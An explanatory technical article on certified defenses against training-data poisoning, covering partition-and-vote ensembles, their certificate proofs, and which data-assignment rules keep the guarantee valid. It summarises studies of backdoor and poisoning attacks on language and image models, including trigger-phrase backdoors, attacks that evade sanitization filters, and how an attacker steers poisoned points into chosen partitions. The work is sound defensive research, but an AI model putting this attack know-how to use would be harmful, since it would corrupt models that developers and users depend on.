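# How training data is divided among models in certified defenses against data poisoning

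## How voting among separately trained models limits the effect of poisoned data

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. A machine-learning model learns its behavior from examples, such as labeled photographs or pages of text, so an attacker who can add, remove or alter some of them can influence the model without touching its code. One family of defenses divides the training data among many models, trains each one separately and has them vote on every input. This makes it possible to prove that a particular prediction would stay the same under a particular amount of tampering. An assignment rule determines which model gets each piece of data. Researchers have proposed rules based on the content of each piece, its similarity to other pieces, who supplied it or when it was collected.

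Some poisoning attackers want to make a model worse overall. Others want it to misclassify one specific input, or want to plant a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a certain phrase or a small patch in an image. Attackers can often get access to the data easily. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) notes that creating a user account can be enough. Developers of large language models also gather much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

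A poisoning attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. A hundred documents were too few. The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes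 behavior.

People also try to poison training data outside the laboratory. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to sabotaged training data in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers would collect it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. It was unclear at the time how many sites would join and whether the companies could filter the data out.

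### Tested defenses and certified ones

Most defenses against poisoning are supported only by evidence that they stopped the attacks they were tested on. A common example is data sanitization, in which the defender removes anomalous-looking points before training. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters against existing attacks, all of which failed. They then designed three new attacks to evade the filters, and these succeeded, partly because poisoned points placed close together make one another look normal. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues warned that testing a defense only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security".

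Those were linear models in 2018, but the pattern has continued. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes the poisoning literature as something of a "cat and mouse" game in which stronger attacks soon break each new defense. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of backdoor defenses, found that existing defenses fail to generalize across types of trigger pattern, especially on large data sets. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presented a poisoning attack that survived all 11 data-level defenses it was tested against.

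A certificate is a proved lower bound on the tampering needed to change one given prediction. If the certificate for a photograph is 9, then no set of 9 or fewer changes to the training data will alter the model's answer for that photograph, even if the changes come from an attack no one has thought of yet. Some earlier work offered guarantees about average accuracy over all test data, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. A certificate needs no assumption about distributions, and it applies to a particular input, which a guarantee about average accuracy does not.

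### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method has three steps.

1. A fixed function, the hash function, turns each training point into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k partitions the point goes to, so every point lands in exactly one. For images Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
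2. The defender trains k base models, one on each partition. No base model sees any data outside its own partition.
3. Given an input to classify, each base model casts one vote for a class. The class with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. Classes have index numbers, and in a tie the smaller index wins.

Ensembles of this type long predate the defense. In bagging, a classical technique for improving accuracy, each model trains on its own random sample of the data, and the same point can appear in many samples. One recommended setting for a variant of bagging gives every model half of the training data. This setting is good for accuracy but would not work as a defense, because a single poisoned point would reach about half of the models.

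A defense can also train each base model on a small random sample and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi compared random sampling with disjoint partitions for a data set of 60,000 points, 50 labels per base model and 200 falsified labels. Under random sampling, each base model has a 15.4% chance of receiving at least one falsified label. With disjoint partitions, at most 16.7% of the base models receive one, which happens when every falsified label falls in a different partition. Disjoint partitions therefore expose only a slightly larger share of the base models in the worst case, and they give an exact certificate with a finite number of models.

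The method requires that the same set of points always produce the same base model. Neural-network training normally uses random starting values and a random order of examples, so retraining on an unchanged partition could produce a model that votes differently. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the points in each partition before training and fix the random seed.

### The certificate and its proof

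Levine and Feizi measure tampering by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of points inserted plus the number removed. Altering a point counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered point may hash to a different partition from the original. If it does, one base model loses a point and another gains one.

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for some rival class $c'$. The certificate is

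$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and equals 0 otherwise. The numerator is the vote margin: the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, adjusted for the tie-breaking rule. The certificate is half the vote margin, rounded down.

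The proof is short. Suppose the clean set $T$ and the poisoned set $U$ differ by at most $\rho$ insertions and removals. Each inserted or removed point belongs to one partition, so at most $\rho$ partitions differ between $T$ and $U$. Every other partition holds exactly the same points as before, produces the same base model and casts the same vote. At most $\rho$ votes change, then, and the worst that one changed vote can do is leave $c$ and go to the rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. After the attack, for every rival,

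$$n_c^U - n_{c'}^U \;\geq\; n_c^T - n_{c'}^T - 2\rho \;\geq\; \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$$

where the second inequality is just the definition of $\rho$ rearranged. A rival with the smaller index is still at least one vote behind. A rival with the larger index can at best draw level, and then it loses the tie. Either way $c$ wins.

The argument covers every poisoned set within the budget, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the training data, the hash function and the training code. It requires each point's hash to depend only on that point, so that tampering with one point cannot move others to different partitions.

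With k = 50, 31 base models might call a photograph a cat, 12 a dog and 7 a fox. If "dog" has a larger index than "cat", the vote margin is 31 − 12 = 19, and the certificate is half of that, rounded down to 9. If "dog" has the smaller index, the margin is 31 − 12 − 1 = 18 and the certificate is still 9. In the worst case, 9 insertions or removals turn 9 cat votes into dog votes, and "cat" still wins by 22 to 21. A tenth could make it 21 to 22. Counted in altered points, the certificate is 4, because each alteration counts as a removal and an insertion, so four use 8 of the 9 allowed changes and a fifth would exceed the limit.

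In practice, the defender has only a training set that may already contain poison. The theorem still applies because the symmetric difference between this set and the clean data is the same in both directions. The defender computes the certificate from the votes of the models trained on this set. If the result is 9, and the two sets differ by at most 9 insertions and removals, then a vote among models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

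### Why the certificate stops at half the number of partitions

The certificate is largest when all k models vote for the same class. The vote margin is then k, or k − 1 if a rival class has a smaller index and would win a tie, so this formula cannot certify more than k/2 insertions or removals. With 50 partitions, the limit is 25, or 24 if a rival would win a tie.

No proof that uses only the votes can give a stronger guarantee, because it has to assume that any change to a partition lets the attacker choose that base model's vote, and an attacker who controls more than half of the votes can elect any class. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding limit for voting ensembles in general. Protection ends at the smallest number of training points that together affect more than half of the base models.

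Souly and colleagues found that 250 inserted points were enough to poison the language models they tested. Because of the ceiling, certifying a classifier against that many points would take at least 500 partitions, and with exactly 500 the vote would have to be unanimous. Each base model would then learn from a five-hundredth of the data. Levine and Feizi found that base models lose accuracy as the number of partitions, k, grows, which makes large voting margins harder to get.

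Certificates can exceed this ceiling by analyzing the base models as well as their votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) considers attackers who can only falsify labels. For each base model, it calculates how many labels in the model's partition an attacker would have to flip to move its vote to each other class, then uses these numbers to find the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, an ensemble with only 10 partitions reached a median certificate of 219 flipped labels among correctly classified test images. Votes alone could have certified at most 5. A similar ensemble with 1,000 partitions reached 173, so here more partitions gave a weaker guarantee. The results are narrow so far, because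 they apply to idealized networks of infinite width, which ordinary wide networks only approximate, and do not cover inserted or removed points.

Ensembles can also withstand more poisoning in practice than their certificates guarantee, since one poisoned point often fails to change a base model's vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, put a black square on 32 of about 1.28 million training images and relabeled them to plant a backdoor. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% of the time against 16 voting models, whose certificates can cover at most 8 poisoned images. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded about 97% of the time even against the ensemble. The ensemble was also only 18% accurate on clean images, compared with 53% for the single model. The robustness beyond the certificate was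 measured against one attack and may not hold against others.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certified prediction can be wrong, because the proof shows only that tampering within the budget would not change it. If 31 of 50 base models make the same mistake, that mistake is as stable as a correct answer with the same vote counts. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated size.

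The proof also does not cover tampering with the input itself. Wang and Feizi point out that the certificate still extends to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the input at test time, because one can compute the votes for the input with the trigger already on it. But if the trigger would fool models trained on clean data, it will fool the ensemble too, and the certificate will show only that the poison did not change the prediction.

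Levine and Feizi certify each test input separately, which lets the attacker use the full budget on a different poisoned training set for each input. A real attacker has to poison one training set that serves for all inputs, so the separate certificates can overstate the effect of an attack on many inputs at once. Suppose four base models vote on two inputs, with ties going to class 1. They vote 1, 1, 2, 3 on the first input and 2, 3, 1, 1 on the second. Class 1 wins both times by two votes to one, and both certificates are 0. An inserted point that changes the vote of the first or second model can overturn the first prediction, and one that changes the vote of the third or fourth can overturn the second, but no single insertion can overturn both. Counting certificates input by input, one would report that neither prediction is safe against one insertion, even though at least one of them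 always stays the same.

Chen and colleagues define collective robustness as the number of predictions that must survive any single attack of a given size. Adding up the individual certificates gives a valid lower bound on this number, though often one that is much too low. This error is safe for the defender because the individual certificates never understate what an attacker can do. Computing the exact number is a hard optimization problem, so they split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and accept a somewhat looser bound.

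### Where the assignment rule comes in

The proof used the assignment rule only once, to show that each inserted or removed point changed one partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem in a general form that makes this clear. If the spread is the largest number of base models that one unit of tampering can affect, a prediction is safe as long as the spread times the number of units of tampering is at most half the vote margin, rounded down. In the example with 31, 12 and 7 votes, a spread of 1 gives a certificate of 9 units and a spread of 3 gives a certificate of 3. Later refinements, such as deliberately overlapping partitions or the run-off round of voting that Rezaei and colleagues added, need more careful counting, but they also start from the number of base models a change can affect.

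A small spread does not help if the base models have learned nothing. Gosch and colleagues applied the basic method to networks of linked items, where a model classifies each item partly from its links. The proof was valid for all the splits described here, but such data sets contain few labels. Splitting one of them into 281 partitions left each base model with an average of 4 labeled items for a task with 7 classes. At 80 partitions, the ensemble's accuracy had already fallen close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model trained on all the data. When they divided the links instead, using more than 50 partitions left the items in each part almost unconnected, and the base models did little better than models that ignore links.

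The rule for dividing the data also determines what the certificate counts. Under the hashing rule above, it counts single inserted or removed points, and someone who contributes a thousand bad points may reach every partition. If the rule instead sends everything from one supplier to the same partition, that supplier can change only one vote however much data it sends, and a certificate of 9 covers nine suppliers. Two rules with the same spread can therefore share a proof but protect against quite different attackers, and their base models can vote quite differently. A good division for a given attacker keeps the spread small and still leaves each base model enough data to learn from.

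## Which assignment rules keep the guarantee valid

For the guarantee to hold, a point's partition may depend on the point itself and on trusted data, but not on other points that the attacker could change, or on their number or order. Hashing meets this condition because each point's hash depends on that point alone. As Levine and Feizi note, poisoning other points, changing how many there are or reordering them then has no effect on where the point goes. Trusted data is allowed because the threat model says the attacker cannot change it, so it is the same in the clean and the poisoned training set.

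Breaking this condition produces no visible error. The defender still gets k partitions of reasonable size, k base models and a set of votes to put into the formula, but the resulting number is no longer a lower bound.

### Ordinary ways of splitting data that fail

The simplest way to make equal partitions is to assign the points to partitions in turn. With six points, a to f, and three partitions, a goes to the first partition, b to the second, c to the third, d to the first again, and so on.

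| Data | Partition 1 | Partition 2 | Partition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | a, d | b, e | c, f |
| After deleting c | a, e | b, f | d |
| After moving d to the end | a, e | b, f | c, d |

Deleting c moves every later point up one place. The attacker's single deletion therefore changes all three partitions, so all three base models may vote differently. In general, deleting a point changes all k partitions if at least k − 1 points come after it. With 50,000 points and 50 partitions, this is true of every point except the last 49.

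Moving d to the end of the list is even worse for the proof, because all three partitions change even though the symmetric difference is zero, since no point is inserted or removed. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) hash each point's content so that the split does not depend on the order of the data. Their classifiers output a set of plausible classes instead of a single one.

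Most of the reshuffled base models would probably vote much as before, since each still trains on a mixed sample of mostly clean points. But a certificate also has to cover an attacker who has the training code and can try many single deletions to find one whose reshuffle overturns a close vote. Sorting the points before dealing them out removes the dependence on file order, but each point's assignment still depends on how many points come before it. If c is deleted, d, e and f still move up one rank, so sorting helps only where the attacker cannot change the items being sorted.

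Keeping partitions balanced fails in a similar way. Suppose each partition can hold two points, and a point whose partition is full goes to the next one. Points a and b hash to partition 1, c and d to partition 2, and e to partition 3, so no point overflows. The attacker inserts a point x that hashes to partition 1 and is processed first. Then x and a fill partition 1, b overflows into partition 2, c fills it, and d overflows into partition 3, so one insertion changes all three partitions. Sending each point to whichever partition is currently smallest has the same flaw, because each point's destination depends on where the earlier points went.

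Cutting at quantiles means sorting the points by some number, such as document length, and cutting the sorted list into equal parts. For example, six documents of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 words form the three groups {10, 20}, {30, 40} and {50, 60}. If an attacker lengthens the 10-word document to 70 words, the groups become {20, 30}, {40, 50} and {60, 70}. One altered document can therefore change all k groups, whereas under content hashing it can change at most two. Fixing the cut points in advance, say at 25 and 45 words, or computing them from trusted documents makes each document's group depend only on its own length. The groups may then be unequal, and an attacker can flood one of them, but this affects only one vote. Clustering methods such as k-means also break the condition, because every point affects the cluster centers.

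Assigning rows by their position in a file is valid only when the attacker can alter rows in place but cannot insert, delete or reorder them, so the row numbers can be trusted. Against this attacker, position gives a better certificate than hashing the content. An altered row stays in its partition and changes one base model, so a certificate of 9 covers nine altered rows. Under hashing, an altered row can move to another partition and change two base models, so the same certificate covers four.

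Identification numbers from a running counter need more care. Once every row has its number, deleting a row doesn't change the other numbers. But if the attacker adds a row during collection, each later row's number is one higher than it would have been. The proof compares the poisoned data with the data the defender would have collected without the attack, and nearly every partition differs between the two.

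### The general theorem

Gosch and colleagues turn the condition into a definition. They divide the data into a set R of trusted objects and a set O of objects that the attacker may poison. The assignment rule h takes as input all of R and a single object o from O, and returns a whole number. Partition i is then

$$P_i = \left(R,\; \{\, o \in O : h(R, o) \equiv i \pmod{k} \,\}\right)$$

so each base model receives all the trusted data plus its own share of the rest. Since h never takes two poisonable objects at once, changing one of them cannot move another. For photographs with content hashing, R is empty and O contains every labeled photograph.

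The condition for safety is the one given earlier. If s is the spread, the largest number of base models that one unit of tampering can affect, and the attacker uses r units, the prediction stays the same as long as

$$s \cdot r \;\leq\; \rho$$

where $\rho$ is half the vote margin, rounded down. The proof is the same as before, except that the attacker can now change up to s·r votes instead of r. Dealing points out in turn has a spread of k. Half the vote margin is never more than k/2, so with that rule the theorem cannot certify even a single change.

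The spread depends on the unit of attack. Under content hashing, it is 1 for an inserted or removed point and 2 for an altered point, which gives the same certificates as the basic method.

The objects in O may be statistically related, as friends in a social network are. This result requires independence only in the assignment, whereas many results in machine learning assume independent data points.

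A spread above 1 can be useful. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, hash the data into k × d small partitions and train k × d base models, each on d of the partitions. A base model still gets 1/k of the data on average, but every point reaches d base models. With k = 3 and d = 3, there are nine base models and the spread is 3. Suppose partition 1 feeds models 1, 2 and 3, partition 2 feeds models 2, 3 and 4, and so on around a circle, and the models vote, in order, cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, fox, cat, cat, horse. If "cat" wins ties, the vote margin is 6 − 1 = 5, and half of that rounds down to 2. A single insertion can affect 3 models, which is more than 2, so the general theorem certifies nothing.

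Counting how the affected models actually vote gives a stronger guarantee. The inserted point reaches three neighboring models, and only two of any three neighbors vote "cat". At worst all three switch to "dog", which makes the result 4 to 4, and "cat" wins the tie. Wang and colleagues prove a certificate based on this kind of count. On CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.87 percentage points over disjoint partitions, but it requires training d times as many models.

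### Hashing a graph's edges and labels

Gosch and colleagues needed the general form because their data are graphs, in which edges, such as citations, connect nodes, such as scientific papers. Each node has features, such as the words in the paper, and some nodes have labels, such as the paper's field. Their attacker can falsify labels and add or remove edges but cannot change the features, so the features are trusted and the rule can use them to assign everything else.

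The rule assigns each label to a partition by applying the MD5 hash function to the features of the labeled node. For an edge, it joins the features of the two connected nodes into one list and hashes it, repeats this with the nodes in the opposite order, and adds the two hashes. The order of the nodes therefore does not affect the edge's partition.

Falsifying a node's label doesn't move the node to a different base model, because the hash uses only the node's features. It therefore counts as one change and affects one base model. Adding or removing an edge also counts as one change and affects one base model, while redirecting an edge counts as a removal and an insertion and can affect two. If an attacker both falsifies labels and changes edges, the two counts are added, so a certificate of 9 covers four falsified labels and five added edges.

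This sum assumes that the defender makes as many label partitions as edge partitions. With 50 label partitions and 200 edge partitions, there would be 200 base models, and four models would have to share each label partition. One falsified label would then affect four votes.

The guarantee holds only if an attacker cannot alter the node features. Every base model receives the features of all nodes, so changing those of one node would change the training data of the whole ensemble.

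Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, instead give each node an index, join the indices of an edge's two nodes into one string and hash that string. This lets them consider attackers who also add nodes, delete them or alter their features, provided that the attack does not change the other nodes' indices. In the version that divides edges, their bound on the number of changed base models counts every edge attached to a tampered node, so adding one node with ten edges can account for ten of the changed models that the certificate tolerates.

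Li and colleagues' version for edges keeps every node, with its features, in every part of the graph. When the task is to classify whole graphs, they first remove the nodes that have no edges left in a given part, because those nodes' features would otherwise still reach that part's base model. They also state the guarantee for classifying single nodes, but Gosch and colleagues object that the protection against altered features holds only for whole graphs, since every node is in every part when single nodes are classified. The objection looks right for nodes with training labels, because a base model trains on such a node's features even in a part where the node has lost all its edges.

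A valid certificate can still be worthless. Gosch and colleagues reran the method with 60 partitions and a version that divides nodes. Its certified accuracy against edge tampering stayed below the accuracy of a plain network that uses no edges and is therefore immune to edge tampering.

### Training has to be repeatable

The proof requires repeatable training as well as disjoint partitions, so Levine and Feizi sort each partition and fix the random seed. Without the sorting, an attacker who reordered a file could change the order in which a network trains on its examples, and so change the network without altering any of them. Stopping training after a fixed number of minutes would also break the requirement, because the number of training steps would depend on how busy the computer was.

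The base models can have different seeds. Levine and Feizi use each partition's number as its seed, which tampering cannot change, and they found that different seeds usually make the ensemble a little more accurate. The effect was largest on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With 3,000 partitions, in a version of the method that defends against falsified labels, accuracy rose from 91.6% with a common seed to 93.9% with separate ones, while the median certificate fell slightly, from 663 labels to 645. A common seed apparently makes the models more likely to make the same mistakes, perhaps because it also determines how the training code randomly crops the images.

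Repeatable training on disjoint data is enough for the guarantee to hold when models predict numbers as well as classes. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) takes the median of the base models' outputs and assumes that a changed base model may output infinity. Suppose five models estimate a house price at 200, 210, 220, 230 and 300 thousand dollars, so the median is 220. One inserted or removed point can raise the median to at most 230, two can raise it to at most 300, and three can raise it without limit.

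### What the base models share

In the general theorem, the base models share all the trusted data and nothing else. This condition is easy to break by accident, because many preparation steps are easiest to do once on the whole data set.

One such step is normalization. Image classifiers usually train on pixels rescaled by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Levine and Feizi noticed that the training code they had built on computed these two constants from the full training set, even for a model trained on only a small part of it. They called this a minor error and recalculated the constants for each partition. When the constants come from the full set, inserting one image among 50,000 moves the average by less than 1/50,000 of the pixel range. That would rarely change a vote, but it changes the input to every base model, so no partition counts as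 untouched and the proof does not apply.

A vocabulary shared among the models can also invalidate the guarantee. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, Si and Zhang (2026) study systems that infer a small program from a few examples, as a spreadsheet does when it learns to extract first names from two or three rows. They divide the examples into groups, infer one program from each group and let the programs vote. Each program is built from a list of text constants and templates, which Si and Zhang fix from clean data before dividing the examples. If the system rebuilt this list from possibly corrupted examples, one bad row could change the programs available to several groups, and the certificate would no longer hold. Si and Zhang acknowledge that fixing the list favors the defense, since a corrupted row cannot add new building blocks. Even so, on a public collection of such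 tasks, the vote margins were close to one, and an attacker who knew the groups reduced the ensemble's accuracy to zero.

Choosing the best version of a model can also leak data. Gosch and colleagues found training on graphs unstable, so they keep the version of each base model from the training pass with the lowest error. They measure that error on half of the base model's own partition, which they set aside from training. A shared test set would leave more data for training, but an attacker who could tamper with it would influence the choice for every model at once.

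When a shared data set is necessary but open to attack, the defender can split it too. Scholten and Günnemann study classifiers that need calibration data, a separate set of labeled examples used to determine how confident the classifier must be to include a class in its answer. With a single confidence threshold, poisoned calibration data could shift the threshold for all predictions. They therefore also hash the calibration data into partitions, calculate a threshold from each one, and include a class only if enough of the resulting answers contain it.

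When an ensemble of language models generates text, its base models also share the text they are continuing. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that this makes it unsound to certify a later token alone. Suppose an ensemble writes a recipe for a chemical solution, and the vote on the quantity has a certificate of 9. That certificate assumes that the preceding words stay the same. If the attacker can change the first word with two poisoned examples, every base model votes on the quantity after reading a different text, and the certificate of 9 no longer applies. It does hold if every token up to and including the quantity has a certificate of at least 9. Nine changes then cannot alter the first token, so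 the base models vote on the second token after the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each token up to the quantity.

The most useful thing for base models to share is learned features. If the attacker can falsify only labels, the images are trusted, so every base model can use features learned from the whole set of unlabeled images. Levine and Feizi do this, as do Mohgaonkar and colleagues. With 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, sharing features raised the average base model's accuracy from 35% to 86%. The resulting certificate covers only falsified labels, because someone who could insert or alter images would poison the shared features and, through them, every vote.

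Many developers instead start from a pretrained model, one that someone else has trained on a large data set, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller data set of their own. Each base model can start from the same pretrained model and fine-tune on its own partition. The certificate then applies only to changes in the fine-tuning data and assumes that the pretrained model can be trusted. Ghitu and Wicker also count changes to a given training or fine-tuning data set, and they list poisoned pre-training data and tampering with a model's weights as separate attacks.

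*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that an attack designed to make a language model's output useless persisted through later training when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The models in that study were trained for 5% of a full run. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) treats the pretrained model and the data for the new task as separate routes for planting a backdoor. In several of its tests without a defense, a backdoor in a pretrained image model still worked more than 90% of the time in the classifier built on top of it.

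Voting offers little protection here because all the base models can inherit the same backdoor. If the trigger makes all 50 models choose the attacker's class, the vote is unanimous and the certificate reaches its maximum of 24 or 25. The certificate is still correct for the fine-tuning data, since 24 changes to that data could not alter the prediction.

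## Hashing or sorting the content of each training point

The simplest valid rule is the content hash described earlier, such as the pixel sum that Levine and Feizi use for images. For example, a four-pixel image with brightness values 12, 200, 35 and 90 has a sum of 337. If there are 50 partitions, dividing 337 by 50 leaves a remainder of 37, so the image goes to partition 37.

The proof works with any deterministic function of the training point. But the base models learn better if the partitions are similar in size, so Levine and Feizi recommend a function whose values range far beyond k and whose remainders modulo k are spread roughly evenly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 255, so their sum can be any integer from 0 to 783,360. If the defender used only the first pixel value with 1,000 partitions, at least 744 of them would be empty.

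Even the pixel sum can distribute data badly. If every pixel in a scanned page is either black (0) or white (255), the sum is a multiple of 255. With 50 partitions, the remainder is then a multiple of 5, so only 10 partitions receive any pages and 40 base models have no training data. With 51 partitions, every page lands in the same one. An ensemble trained on such partitions would be useless, although its certificate would still be valid.

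Wang and colleagues kept the pixel sum in 2022. Gosch and colleagues use MD5, a standard function that turns data of any length into a 128-bit number. It works on text and tables as well as images. A tiny change in the data gives a completely different number, so regular patterns like the one in the scanned pages disappear. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, but this is harmless here because two points with the same hash land in the same partition and together affect one vote. It does matter for digital signatures, and security specialists no longer trust MD5 for them.

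Exact copies always go to the same partition, so an attacker who inserts a thousand copies of one image changes at most one vote. The attacker can spread the copies across partitions by making a different small change to one pixel in each.

### What to include in the hash

The defender has to decide whether to hash a photograph's label along with its image. Suppose the hash includes the label, and an attacker relabels a cat photograph as a dog. The photograph might move from partition 12 to partition 37. One base model then loses a point and another gains a wrongly labeled one, so changing one label can affect two votes. If the hash uses only the image, the photograph stays in partition 12 and only one vote can change. A certificate of 9 then covers nine falsified labels instead of four.

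Leaving the label out costs nothing in the guarantee against other attacks. An inserted or removed photograph still affects one partition, and an altered image still affects up to two. By the general theorem, the prediction is safe as long as

$$\text{inserted} + \text{removed} + \text{relabeled} + 2 \times \text{altered images} \;\leq\; \rho$$

where $\rho$ is half the vote margin, rounded down. A certificate of 9 would cover, for example, one inserted photograph, four falsified labels and two altered images.

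Levine and Feizi point out that the pixel sum leaves out the label. Their general certificate still counts a falsified label as two changes, because it measures tampering by the symmetric difference. Their published results for general attacks therefore understate the protection against falsified labels by about half.

Likewise, an attacker can change anything else the hash leaves out without moving the point to another partition. But points that match on everything the hash includes always go to the same partition, so leaving out too much groups many points together and makes the partitions uneven.

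### What an attacker gains by knowing the hash

Anyone who knows the hash function can choose where a poisoned point goes. With the pixel sum and 50 partitions, an attacker can reach any partition by brightening or darkening at most 25 pixels by one level each, and nobody would see the difference. With MD5, the attacker makes small random changes until the hash assigns the point to the chosen partition, which takes 50 tries on average and only an instant on a computer.

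This does not weaken the certificate, which already covers the case where every poisoned point lands in a different partition. An attacker who does not know the hash will usually do less damage than in that case.

One reason is that some points land together. If r points each fall into one of k partitions at random, any given partition escapes all of them with probability $(1 - 1/k)^r$, so the average number of partitions reached is

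$$k\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^r\right)$$

With 50 partitions, the numbers are as follows.

| Inserted points | Partitions reached if the attacker chooses | Partitions reached at random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 31.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 43.4 |
| 250 | 50 | 49.7 |

Knowing the hash helps an attacker little if they have very few points, which rarely land in the same partition, or very many, which reach nearly every partition anyway. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to poison their language models. Assigned at random, that many documents would reach almost all of 50 partitions. With 500 partitions, they would reach about 197 at random, or 250 if the attacker chose a different partition for each document.

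A blind attacker also wastes points on base models that already vote for the attacker's target class. In the earlier vote of 31 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for "fox", with ties going to "cat", an attacker who knows the hash and can control every model it poisons needs ten points, one for each of ten models that vote "cat". A random point lands on a "dog" model 24% of the time, which achieves nothing, and on a "fox" model 14% of the time, which narrows the gap by one vote instead of two. On average, the blind attacker has to reach between 14 and 15 partitions to overturn the result, which takes about 17 points.

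The defender could try to keep attackers from knowing which model each point goes to by using a keyed hash, which mixes a secret number into the calculation. The rule is still a fixed function of each point, so the certificate remains valid. It does not get larger, because the proof covers every possible set of poisoned points, including the set that an attacker with the key would choose. In the example, the certificate is 9 with or without a key, even though an attacker who lacks the key would probably need about 17 poisoned points instead of 10.

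In principle, a secret key could support a larger guarantee that holds with high probability, because 25 randomly placed points have only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of all landing in different partitions when there are 50 partitions. But such a guarantee would cover only attackers who choose their data without learning anything about the key. An attacker who could see the base models' individual votes might work out where earlier poisoned points had gone, so the defender would have to hide those votes or draw a new key for each training run.

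A key can do harm if the defender uses the training data to choose it. Suppose a defender tries twenty keys and keeps the one that gives the most accurate ensemble. The choice then depends on the whole training set, so a single poisoned point could change the key and move nearly every point to a different partition. To prevent this, the defender has to pick the key without looking at the data. A key chosen this way takes little effort to add and is probably worth having, but the certificate should not rely on it.

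### Hashing compared with random sampling

The main alternative is to train each base model on its own random sample. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives certificates for three sampling methods: drawing a fixed number of points without repeats, drawing a fixed number with repeats allowed, and including each point independently with a fixed probability.

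In the comparison by Levine and Feizi described earlier, hashing exposed only slightly more of the ensemble in the worst case. With 60,000 training points, 50 labels per base model and 200 falsified labels, a random sample misses all the falsified ones with a probability of about $(1 - 200/60{,}000)^{50}$, or 84.6%, so the chance that a base model is poisoned is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{60{,}000 - 200}{50}}{\binom{60{,}000}{50}} \approx 0.154$$

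With disjoint partitions, the falsified labels can reach at most 200 of 1,200 base models, or 16.7%. This is higher than the 15.4% under random sampling only because some labels would land in the same partition if they were placed at random. By the formula for partitions reached, 200 points placed at random in 1,200 partitions reach about 184 on average, which is also 15.4%. To be safe, the winning class needs a lead of twice the poisoned share, which is about 31% of the votes under random sampling and 33% with disjoint partitions.

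Hashing requires this slightly larger lead, but it gives the defender an exact certificate. Under random sampling, the guarantee applies to the vote that would result from training one model on each possible sample. There are far too many samples for that, so the defender trains models on some of them and estimates the full vote. With hashing, only the k trained models vote, so the defender can count every vote.

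Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out the estimate for samples with repeats. They trained 1,000 models and accepted a probability of 0.001 that at least one of the certificates for 10,000 test images would be wrong, which leaves very little room for error on each image. By their formula, if all 1,000 models vote for the same one of ten classes, the defender can conclude only that at least 98.2% of all possible models would do so. If there are only 50 models and they all agree, the lower bound is 69%.

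The 0.001 also covers only a fixed number of test images. Wang and colleagues object that an online service may answer an unlimited number of queries, so the total probability of a wrong certificate keeps growing. However, random sampling has the advantage that the theorem of Jia and colleagues allows training itself to be random, whereas hashing requires training to be repeatable.

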